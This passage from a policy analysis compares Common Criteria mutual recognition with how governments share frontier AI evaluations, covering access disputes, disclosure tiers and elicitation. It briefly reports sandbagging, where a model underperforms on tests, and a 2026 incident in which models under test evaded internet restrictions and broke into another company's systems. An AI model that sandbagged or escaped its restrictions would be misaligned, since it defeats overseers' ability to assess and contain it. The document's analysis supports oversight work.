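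In the United States, the security agency's influence may have grown too. The NSA and NIST set up the American scheme together, but by 2007 NIST's only role was to accredit laboratories, a NIST manager told Route Fifty. Some companies felt they had lost influence over decisions since the leadership changed. This is weak evidence that the NSA designed the 2014 ceiling, since every member had to agree to it.

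Governments did not need a lower ceiling to keep control, which is the main difficulty with this explanation. A member that recognises an EAL4 certificate can still require its agencies to buy something else, as the United States already did for national security systems. Governments even gave up some control under the collaborative profiles, because they have to agree on the requirements with other countries. The lower ceiling was also a poor way to protect domestic industry, because it made exports harder for any company with an EAL4 certificate, wherever it was based.

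Industrial interests may explain more about smart cards, where they favoured recognition. According to ENISA, EU law makes several of the profiles that the SOG-IS members recommend compulsory for products such as the devices that create secure electronic signatures. European companies needed deep certificates to sell these products, and repeating the evaluation in each country would have been expensive. The members therefore had a reason, which they lacked for most other products, to do years of joint work on smart cards. They do not give this motive in the agreement.

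### The ceiling and the exception have different causes

The table rates how well each explanation fits the five facts.

| Fact | Secrecy | Competence | Comparability and cost | National control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling lowered in 2014 | Poorly | Partly | Well | Partly |
| "Achievable common level" | Poorly | Partly | Well | Poorly |
| EAL7 kept for smart cards | Poorly | Partly | Well | Partly |
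| Proof of competence above EAL4 | Poorly | Well | Partly | Poorly |
| Exception at every level | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Well |

National control is the only good explanation of the exception. The evidence is indirect, because no drafter gave a reason for the exception, but none of the other three explanations accounts for why a government can refuse a shallow certificate from an agency it trusts.

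Comparability and cost are the best-supported explanations for the ceiling since 2014, based on what the members said and did. Competence comes second and matters most above the ceiling. The European experience suggests that before governments recognise deep evaluations, they need an agreed method for the type of product and evidence that each newcomer can apply it. If the evaluators were not competent, certificates issued under the same method would look alike but mean different things. Competent evaluators were enough for four European agencies until 2010, even without a common method, but the members gave up that approach for most products as the group grew.

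The reason for the original choice of EAL4 is much less certain. The Common Criteria treats EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economic for an existing product line, and it was apparently also the highest at which independent American laboratories worked. The founders may simply have agreed to recognise everything that ordinary commercial evaluation could deliver. Secrecy could have helped to keep EAL5 and above out of the original arrangement, since the NSA handled evaluations at those levels in the United States. But the NSA may equally have kept this work because few others could do it, or because the American government wanted the final say on those products.

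## What governments now share about frontier AI evaluations

No government appears to have formally accepted another government's evaluation of a frontier AI model in place of its own. By the end of 2026, governments had shared testing methods, run some tests together and exchanged findings, but none had publicly promised to rely on another's verdict. The lack of a public promise is not strong evidence that none exists, since intelligence partners could keep one secret, though a government that wanted to spare AI companies repeated tests would have good reason to announce it.

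### Four ways to cooperate

Suppose an American company lets the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test a new model before release, and the Canadian government also wants to know whether the model could help someone attack a power station. AISI could give the Canadians its test software and advice so they can do their own evaluation. AISI and its Canadian counterpart could test the model together. AISI could tell the Canadians what it found and let them decide how much to rely on it. Or Canada could have agreed in advance to give the British finding the same weight as one of its own, which is what recognition means under the Common Criteria.

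| Practice | What Canada gets | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing methods | Software, test designs and advice | Common, including among the ten members of an international network |
| Testing jointly | A part in the work and the findings | Occasional |
| Sharing results | Findings that it may use or ignore | Agreed between some allies, partly through intelligence channels |
| Formal acceptance | A finding that it has agreed to treat as its own | No known case |

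A government can receive another's results without formally agreeing to accept them. Sharing and acceptance are easy to confuse because in both cases one government learns what another found. If AISI reported that the model was harmless and a Canadian minister doubted it, the minister could order another test, provided Canada had only received the finding. If Canada had agreed to accept British findings, it would need an exception to refuse this one.

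Canada and the United Kingdom renewed their cooperation on AI security in October 2026. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they plan regular exchanges on the capabilities of frontier models, the new risks they bring and how to evaluate them. They can share sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two governments are still only "exploring" coordinated evaluations.

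In their announcement, the two governments say they want to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". "Recognition" here seems to concern how organisations secure their AI systems. Neither government undertook to accept the other's test results, though common standards could be a first step towards that.

Norway and the United Kingdom made a looser agreement a month later. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers committed to "explore" several kinds of collaboration. These include sharing good practice in testing and exchanging knowledge of what advanced systems can do, but not accepting each other's evaluations.

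### The international network

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science share methods through it. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

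The members founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They changed the name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a new focus reflecting long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name suits a group that wants to agree on how to measure AI models and can leave each member to judge which are safe.

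In February 2026 the members announced that they had so far agreed on principles on the objective of an evaluation, transparency and reproducibility, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). For a cyberattack test, this presumably means that evaluators should state what they want to find out, explain how they tested the model and record enough about the test for someone else to repeat it.

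NIST (2026), the standards institute to which the US centre for AI testing belongs, called the consensus "preliminary" and said the centre would continue to advocate for American interests in the network.

The members did not settle how to evaluate a whole AI system in addition to the model inside it. A company may sell the same model with different instructions, tools and safeguards, and a result for the bare model does not show how each product will behave. A government that receives a foreign result therefore needs to know what the evaluators tested. The Singaporean institute has since published advice on evaluating whole systems, which covers realistic test environments and ways to measure both the outcome and how the system reached it.

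They also left open what information evaluators should share. In response, the Canadian institute argued for "maximum transparency" about an evaluation's purpose and method, but "selective disclosure" of sensitive material. Evaluators would withhold test material on cyberattacks or on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, as well as successful ways of bypassing a model's safeguards. Publishing these could help someone misuse a model. It could also spoil the test, because a developer might train a later model on the questions, deliberately or not.

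In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers automated evaluations of large language models, in which software runs the tests. UK AISI says the guidance explains how to choose tests that fit the purpose, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities and keep proper records.

Foreign results are hard to interpret because they depend on elicitation, the work evaluators do to draw out a model's abilities. A model may fail a task when simply asked to do it, but succeed with better tools, more attempts or more computing time. If a Japanese team spends an afternoon testing a model and a British team spends a month on the same model, the British team will probably find more abilities. Both reports could be accurate, but a government that compared them might wrongly conclude that the Japanese team had tested a weaker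 model.

The network wrote the guidance mainly for independent evaluators outside government, and hopes it will make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance does not commit members to accepting each other's findings. The network plans further guidance, particularly on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision.

Even comparable results may be more useful to one government than to another. The French institute advised evaluators with limited resources to decide first whom a result is for, what decision it will inform and which findings would change that decision. A test that helps a British minister decide whether to warn hospitals about a model may be of little use to a French official deciding whether the model's developer has broken the law.

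Institutes also share software. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation framework. They therefore don't have to build their own tools, and they can repeat a British test more easily if AISI also shares the tasks.

### Joint tests

The closest cooperation on unreleased models that governments have disclosed was between the American and British AI safety institutes in 2024. In April, the two countries agreed to develop tests together. In August, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to models before and after release, and planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to both companies. These agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).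 The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June.

The institutes published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and another on OpenAI's o1 in December. Both reports covered biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development. The institutes also tested the Claude model's safeguards. Each institute ran its own tests, and the reports presented both sets of findings. Readers could see where different methods led to similar conclusions, but neither government had to rely on the other's work.

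The institutes kept working with the same companies. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in October 2025 that both institutes were helping them test and strengthen their models' safeguards.

In an exercise published in 2025, members of the wider network also jointly tested two models whose weights anyone can download. They translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, including Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether the models would refuse harmful requests. The prompts dealt with violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

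The members found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and so did the automated grader's agreement with the human reviewers. A government should therefore hesitate to rely on a foreign result for a model that its citizens will use in a language other than the one tested, even if the evaluators did everything properly.

Cooperation was relatively easy in this case because every member could get the models without asking permission, and the prompts tested whether a model would refuse a request, which reveals much less than a working attack. Testing whether an unreleased model can break into a protected network would raise much harder questions about who may see the model and the results.

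### Access before release

AISI depends on companies to give it unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to demand them and that changing this would require legislation.

The American government also has voluntary agreements, but with domestic companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier deals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that the centre would assess cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security risks.

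In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which summarises Politico's reporting, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

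The effect on AISI differed between companies. Anthropic did not give it access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to certain American organisations. But AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, as its director told a parliamentary committee that month.

The Trump administration then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American companies could again give AISI early access. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed the report, without immediate comment from the White House or the companies. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, announced the change the next day. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he was confident that AISI would test the latest models, but told Bloomberg that a country that relied on foreign technology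 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The restriction lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. The American official attributed it to the order in which governments saw the models, not to any fault in British testing, so better methods or more comparable results would not have helped AISI. The White House also wanted its own test first, although an institute with a longer record was available to do one.

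Commentators disagreed about what the episode meant. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, one argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network that depends on American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent" and thought AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex thought the real weakness was relying on companies to volunteer, and wanted governments to make independent testing compulsory.

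Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already criticised American restrictions on foreign access that summer, arguing that keeping allied institutes away from advanced cyber models weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. The case for the restrictions is that a model that can find unknown flaws in American systems could do the same for a foreign agency that received it first, even a friendly one. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* sees signs of this thinking in both countries, whose testing bodies have moved from "safety" towards "security".

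### One British evaluation and what it reveals

AISI's results for two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, illustrate what a foreign government can learn from a public report. The Zero Energy test simulated the computer network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. AISI considered it the hardest cyberattack test it had designed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed it, and the newer model finished in just over five hours without human help. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

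AISI also reported the test conditions. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. The result therefore does not show that a criminal could use the public version of a model to attack a well-defended bank's network.

AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". The models had carried out original security research on their own, which AISI had not seen before, and it believed that their abilities "likely exceed what we have shared". In context, that phrase probably means that the test did not push the models to their limits, though it could also suggest that AISI was withholding some findings.

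The newspaper's account leaves out the layout of the network, its weaknesses, the route the models took and the content of their original research. An evaluator who followed the Canadian advice on selective disclosure would withhold most of this, because it could help attackers. AISI also has a practical reason to withhold details, because it plans to use the test on other companies' models, and five months' work would lose much of its value if a developer could train a model on the solution.

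A foreign institute would want these same details when deciding whether to rely on the result. From the public account, Canadian experts could not tell whether Zero Energy resembles a real company's network or contains an unrealistically easy way in. They would have to trust AISI or get the details privately. The October partnership provides a channel for sensitive reports, though the two governments have not said whether they will use it for complete tests.

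### Whether a foreign result counts in law

A government can formally accept a foreign evaluation only if the result can count towards one of its own decisions or requirements. In the United Kingdom, AISI's testing is voluntary, so companies have no legal duty to be tested that an American result could satisfy.

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of the network's members. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It may evaluate a model itself if the information it has requested from the developer is insufficient, or if it needs to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

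The Act does not require the Commission to accept a foreign government's evaluation instead, but a British finding might still influence it. Developers of the most capable models must carry out and document their own evaluations, and could presumably submit AISI's results as supporting evidence. The Commission would be free to decide how much weight to give them.

The EU's AI Act allows foreign assessors in some cases. Some AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as certain biometric identification systems, may need an assessment by an outside body. A body from a non-EU country can carry it out if that country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets equivalent conditions. This provision does not cover the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models.

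In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government testing. Because testing is voluntary, as it is in the United Kingdom, companies have no testing requirement that a foreign result could satisfy. American officials could still rely on a British test when deciding how urgently to examine a model, but the White House's request in September suggests that they wanted to see new models for themselves first.

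Illinois has a law on audits of AI developers. Under an audit requirement, a foreign institute's report is more likely to serve as evidence for the audit than to replace it. How far an auditor could rely on the report would depend on whom the law accepts as an auditor and how much of the work the auditor must do independently.

### Proposals for sharing the work

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries to help make frontier models safe. The offer, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, could lead to AISI testing models for governments that have no institute of their own. Burnham did not say whether those governments would have to accept AISI's findings, or whether AISI could share what it learned from an American company's unreleased model with them.

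He also wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion. One of his four proposed principles is independent verification, meaning that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). American support is doubtful, because Donald Trump has repeatedly rejected international rules for AI.

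One argument for dividing the work is that the American centre has much less money than AISI. It receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which uses the centre's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, could therefore save considerable effort by using British tests. But the comparison leaves out other American bodies, such as intelligence agencies, that may also examine models.

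In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a World Internet Conference report with many contributors from Chinese companies and research institutes, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) make the broader proposal that countries coordinate safety evaluations to produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Their main reason is that the risks cross borders while the ability to assess them is uneven. Most of the 24 countries they examined had made relatively good progress in setting up institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance.

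Countries in that position would be the least able to check a shared result, although they would gain the most from it. Selective disclosure also makes it hard to provide evidence that everyone can review. A country could review the purpose, method and overall findings of a cyberattack test without seeing the tasks, but it might then miss a flaw in them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh left military uses out of their report, so their proposal does not address information that a defence ministry would want to keep secret.

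In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an international agency that would grow out of the institutes' network and be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would develop common safeguards and monitor whether each country's regulation met them. Countries without an approved system would eventually lose access to the most advanced AI chips. The agency's checks could let a government trust foreign regulation without repeating every test.

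Belfield's plan assumes that frontier models will continue to need vast numbers of scarce chips, and he acknowledged that the case for it would be much weaker otherwise. The plan also needs American cooperation, because its sanction builds on existing chip export controls. He expected such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri are more cautious about relying on foreign evaluators. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" in technical fields because it does not belong to either AI superpower. But they argue that some uses, especially in critical infrastructure, will need "sovereign assurance", meaning evaluations by domestic firms that meet a high standard. The UK Accreditation Service could certify these firms, and AISI could help set the requirements.

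Governments could also divide the information by sensitivity, publishing the general findings and sending the details only to close allies. Canada and the United Kingdom have begun to do this through Five Eyes channels. Extending the system to the whole network would be harder, because only four of the ten members belong to the Five Eyes. France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the EU would need separate arrangements before they could see the evidence behind the most sensitive results.

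## Where the comparison between IT products and AI models holds

Canada and the United Kingdom can exchange sensitive reports on frontier models, but neither has promised to rely on the other's findings. The history of the Common Criteria suggests how far such promises might go. Written out as premises, the argument from precedent is this:

1. Governments widely accept each other's shallow evaluations of IT products. They accept deep ones mainly where they share a method and trust the evaluators, and they decide for themselves about products that will protect classified information.
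2. Credible tests of the most dangerous AI capabilities require deep access to the model and secret knowledge of threats.
3. The details of such a test would do at least as much harm in the wrong hands as the details of a deep product evaluation.
4. A finding about an AI model, like a certificate, stays true long enough for another government to use it.
5. Governments have an agreed method for testing AI models, as they had for IT products.
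6. A government that refuses a foreign finding can test the model itself or do without it, as it can with an IT product.
7. Governments will therefore accept each other's routine evaluations of AI models, but will judge the most dangerous capabilities themselves.

Premises 2 and 3 are the reason to expect governments to refuse foreign assessments where the danger is greatest. Premises 4 and 5 matter for routine evaluations, because a government can hardly accept a result that is out of date or came from an unfamiliar method. Premise 6 is easy to overlook, but it helps explain why governments were able to refuse certificates, since a refusal usually led to nothing worse than a second evaluation.

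Premise 1 describes the arrangements fairly well as they have worked since 2014. Governments once accepted much more, which could count against the premise. Until 2010, members of the European agreement recognised some agencies' certificates up to EAL7 for every type of product. But they gave this up for most products as the group grew, and an AI arrangement that went beyond a few close allies would resemble the larger group. A more lasting worry is that there is little history to generalise from. The Common Criteria arrangement, the SOG-IS agreement and the EUCC use the same standard and involve many of the same agencies, so they are closer to one precedent than to three.

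### Depth and danger

An assurance level records how deeply evaluators examined a product, but governments worried about an AI model want to know what it can do. An evaluator with no access to a model's design could still discover a serious danger by asking it one question. A limit on the depth of evaluation that governments will recognise therefore does not directly show which dangers they will let someone else judge.

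The Common Criteria standard recommends its higher assurance levels for riskier uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies, and likewise suggests the higher ones for risks that people are more concerned about.

| Level | What the auditors can examine | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 |
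| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Months | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models and training data, and any process they choose | Several years | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, with tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, described AAL-3 as at least very difficult to achieve at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible. An audit at AAL-4 might also need staff with security clearances.

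These levels also measure how thorough the examination is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, as Brundage and colleagues note. On both scales, depth is linked to danger only through advice about when to examine something closely. The argument from precedent needs a firmer link, so premise 2 is that a credible test of a dangerous capability requires depth and secrecy. A cyberattack test and a biological test suggest that this is partly true.

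### A cyberattack test

AISI ran two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards in Zero Energy, its simulated attack on a company network. A member of the public could not have done this. Nothing in the published account suggests that AISI also needed the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or records of their training.

This is roughly the access that auditors have at AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues expect these auditors to notice if a model can write working code for an attack, but not to find abilities that need sophisticated elicitation or anything that the company is hiding. The model itself might also do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors would look for that at AAL-2, using some access to the model's internals.

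How much access evaluators need therefore depends on the result. If a model completes the attack, a sceptic can question whether the network was realistic, but not whether the model could get through it. If the model fails, the evaluators have to show that they tried hard enough and that nobody concealed anything, which takes deeper access. A developer that wants to avoid a second evaluation abroad will usually present a reassuring result. So premise 2's claim about access holds for the results that companies would most like other governments to recognise.

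Secret knowledge seems less important in this kind of test, because skilled engineers can presumably build a realistic network using publicly known weaknesses. But the Canadian government in our example wanted to know about power stations, and the evaluators would need to know how Canadian operators defend them. Canada may not want to share this even with the United Kingdom. It could still accept AISI's finding about the model's general ability and do the rest of the assessment itself.

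### A biological test

In a biological test, evaluators may need only the model's answers, but their questions may be too dangerous to show to anyone else. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes such a test in a trial by AISI and Anthropic. AISI wanted to keep its biology questions and answers from Anthropic, and Anthropic wanted to keep its model's weights from AISI. OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy technology, put both in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that hid each side's data from the other. Anthropic could read the code that fed the questions to the model, but not the questions. After setup, the test took less than two hours. OpenMined would have to scale up the system to handle the largest frontier models.

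Secret knowledge need not prevent a test, but a third government such as Canada could learn only the trial's score. It could not inspect the questions to see whether they covered the knowledge that matters most. A high score also does not show whether the model would help a real person in a laboratory. Evaluators investigate that through human uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have, for example, only an internet search.

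| Test and result | Is deep access to the model needed? | Is secret knowledge of threats needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack test, model succeeds | No | Only to apply the result to real systems |
| Cyberattack test, model fails | Yes, to rule out hidden ability | Only to apply the result to real systems |
| Biological questions, model does well | No | Yes, to write the questions |
| Biological questions, model does badly | Yes, to rule out hidden ability | Yes, to write the questions |

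Product certification does not have this difference between alarming and reassuring results, because a product that fails its evaluation gets no certificate. One of the arrangement's most practical rules therefore does not transfer well to AI. Under this rule, as BSI describes it, Japan can treat a German EAL4 certificate as EAL2 and safely ignore the deeper work, because a firewall that passed at EAL4 has also met the requirements of EAL2.

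A government that recognised only the shallow part of a foreign AI evaluation could wrongly conclude that a model was harmless. A quick test might find nothing, for example, while three months of expert work revealed a serious ability. A recognition arrangement for AI with an assurance ceiling would therefore need an exception for adverse findings from deeper testing.

### What a leak would expose

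If someone leaked the technical report on our German firewall, attackers would learn about its flaws. The firewall's users would be at risk until they replaced it or the company fixed the flaws, but people with other firewalls would mostly be unaffected.

A leaked AI evaluation could do wider damage than a leaked IT product evaluation. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian AI institute warns that some test sets may need detailed questions and answers on how to make weapons or conduct cyberattacks. Someone could use a leaked test set without access to the tested model, and the developer could not undo the leak by updating the model.

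Other parts of an AI evaluation are closer to the firewall report. For example, a way round a model's safeguards is a flaw that the developer can try to fix. Some secrets in product evaluation are also general. European governments have shared the SOG-IS catalogue for years, even though it would help people attack chips from many manufacturers, so perhaps they can share a biological test set too.

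Governments could probably share a test set for biological weapons risk, but with fewer people than they share the catalogue of smart-card attacks. A criminal who obtained the catalogue would usually still need the card, costly equipment and considerable skill, and would typically be after money or a false identity. A biological weapon could kill people in countries that had no part in the exchange. A government therefore has to trust a recipient's security more to share the test set than to share the catalogue.

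The existing advice on disclosure is cautious. ISED distinguishes between disclosure to the public, to trusted bodies such as other governments, and to the developer. Evaluators could securely share their methods for getting round safeguards with members of the international network. They should share dangerous test sets only in limited cases, with vetted recipients who need them for a legitimate purpose. Everyone else would learn how the evaluators built and checked the test set, and might see some invented examples.

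The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has a similar scheme for biological evaluations. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* separates information to share publicly, information to share only with trusted experts, and information not to share externally. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

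Under schemes like these, most governments would learn about as much as a Common Criteria member learns from a public certification report. Common Criteria members could accept that because a few foreign experts had watched each certification body at work. Foreign experts could also watch an institute run a biological evaluation, without taking the test questions away with them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies could vet and supervise independent evaluators who work inside them, and limit what those evaluators take away. Governments could adapt these rules for each other's experts, so premise 3 makes recognition harder but does not rule it out.

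### Results that change with the test conditions

A product certificate doesn't cover the firewall's next release, just as an assessment of an AI model doesn't cover the model's next update. But a buyer can keep using the certified version of the firewall, whereas people who use an AI model over the internet often get whatever version the company is running that day, with whatever safeguards it has chosen. An EUCC certificate can last five years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion from an AI audit may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks".

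A model's test result depends on the evaluators' choices. ISED's examples are temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's answers are, and the instructions that accompany each question. The number of attempts also matters, because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply after hundreds of rephrasings.

Poor elicitation can hide a model's abilities, but evaluators can also overestimate them. Evaluators may adjust their prompts so closely to the test questions that the score is too high, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that the international network NAAIMES completed in Seoul.

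Chance adds further uncertainty. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On a different set of similar questions, it could plausibly score anywhere from 74 to 89. The same calculation gives a range of about 79 to 92 for a score of 87. If Canada restricted any model that scored above 85, a British result of 83 and a Japanese result of 87 would lead to opposite decisions, although the evaluators could not be confident that the difference was real.

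In the network's 2025 exercise, the strength of the safeguards varied across the ten languages tested, which is direct evidence that results vary with test conditions. But the exercise measured refusals, so it is better evidence about safeguards than about capabilities.

The evidence on capabilities is more general. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, found that current evaluations often fail to anticipate how models perform in the real world. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, attributes this partly to inflated test scores and to test environments that differ from real use. Another reason may be the focus on testing models alone. They have received a large share of the research, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to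 models)?* (2026).

Premise 4 is more convincing for findings that a model can do something dangerous than for findings that it can't. If a model has completed an attack on a simulated network, the developer can add safeguards, but the model keeps the ability unless the developer retrains it. A finding that the model could not complete the attack may become outdated as soon as someone gives the model better tools.

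An arrangement could deal with part of this problem by attaching conditions to each result. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also check that the company is deploying the model they examined. Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend continuous assessment inside companies, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. Either approach would make a recognising government dependent on regular updates from abroad, whereas Japan can rely on a German firewall certificate for years without any further updates from Germany.

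### Whether AI evaluation has an agreed method

The founders of the Common Criteria wrote the criteria before they recognised each other's results. According to an early introduction, they published version 1.0 for comment in January 1996 and version 2.0 in May 1998, after two years of review and trials. The foreword to a later edition, Common Criteria (1999), says that the recognition arrangement followed version 2.0, and five governments signed the arrangement in October 1998. By then American evaluators had been grading products for 15 years.

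Governments have much less experience of testing AI models than IT products. The British and American governments set up their institutes in 2023. The network's first guidance covers only automated evaluations. NAAIMES leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents and expert-level skills, human uplift studies, and the interpretation of results. The guidance therefore does not fully cover Zero Energy, in which the models acted as agents, or a study of whether a model helps people in a laboratory. Governments would most need these kinds of test to assess the capabilities they fear.

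NAAIMES says that many of its recommendations also apply to agents, and refers evaluators to other documents for the rest. One is American guidance, which NIST described in February 2026 as a draft for public comment. The network's members have started work on agents, and in 2025 they jointly tested some for fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

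The Common Criteria was not fully mature in 1998, however. ISO had not yet published it as an international standard when the five governments signed. In 2012, after governments had been recognising EAL4 certificates for years, the evaluation method still gave laboratories no concrete tests for particular types of product. Governments might therefore accept AI evaluations before the method for conducting them is complete.

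Common Criteria members at first recognised EAL3 and EAL4 work without a detailed method, but later stopped recognising most of it, citing concerns about comparability. The members also had licensed laboratories, national certification bodies and shadow certification to make up for some of the gaps in the method, and the AI network appears to have no equivalent.

A standard method may also be harder to write for AI. NAAIMES recommends always grading answers the same way, but lets evaluators prompt each model differently if they want to know the most it can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. If two institutes use identical prompts, their results will be easier to compare, but both may underestimate the same model. For a dangerous capability, this is usually worse than if they disagreed, because then somebody would at least know there was a problem.

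Agreed tests also go out of date, because a test can't distinguish between the best models once they all score near the top. SOG-IS experts have to update their attack catalogue too, but a new frontier model can make a test obsolete the first time evaluators use it. Premise 5 is therefore partly true for automated tests of models and mostly false for the tests that matter most to the argument.

### When a government cannot test the model

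If Spain rejects a German certificate for an encryption device, it can test the device itself or buy another one. Canada may have neither option with an American model. The company may refuse to give Canadian evaluators early access, and refusing to buy the model would not protect Canada, because an attacker in another country could still use it against a Canadian power station. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that everyone outside the AI companies bears risks that they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

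Charnock and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which models being tested inside OpenAI got round restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face was neither buying nor testing the models. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, then spent six days investigating at OpenAI, but they could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. A foreign government would presumably have had even less access. Most outside evaluations would not have covered the internal controls that failed, because evaluators usually test a model from outside the company before its release.

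IT products can also harm people who never bought them. The weak keys in Estonian identity cards were a problem for anyone who relied on a signature made with one of the cards. And some governments can get access to AI models without the developer's voluntary cooperation. The European Commission can demand access under the AI Act, and anyone can test a model whose weights have been published. But few governments have the Commission's powers, and by the time weights are published it is too late to prevent the release. Premise 6 therefore fails for most countries, at least before a model is released.

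Where the comparison fails, recognition would have a different purpose. Under the Common Criteria, recognition saves a vendor from a second evaluation. If Canada cannot carry out a second evaluation, accepting the British one saves nobody any work. Canada would probably also act on a British warning without an agreement, because it would have no better information. It would gain more from assurances that the findings will keep coming and that its experts can check how AISI reached them. A suitable agreement would therefore put most of the duties on the institute that does the testing, which might have to report promptly, describe exactly which model it tested, and let foreign experts watch the tests.

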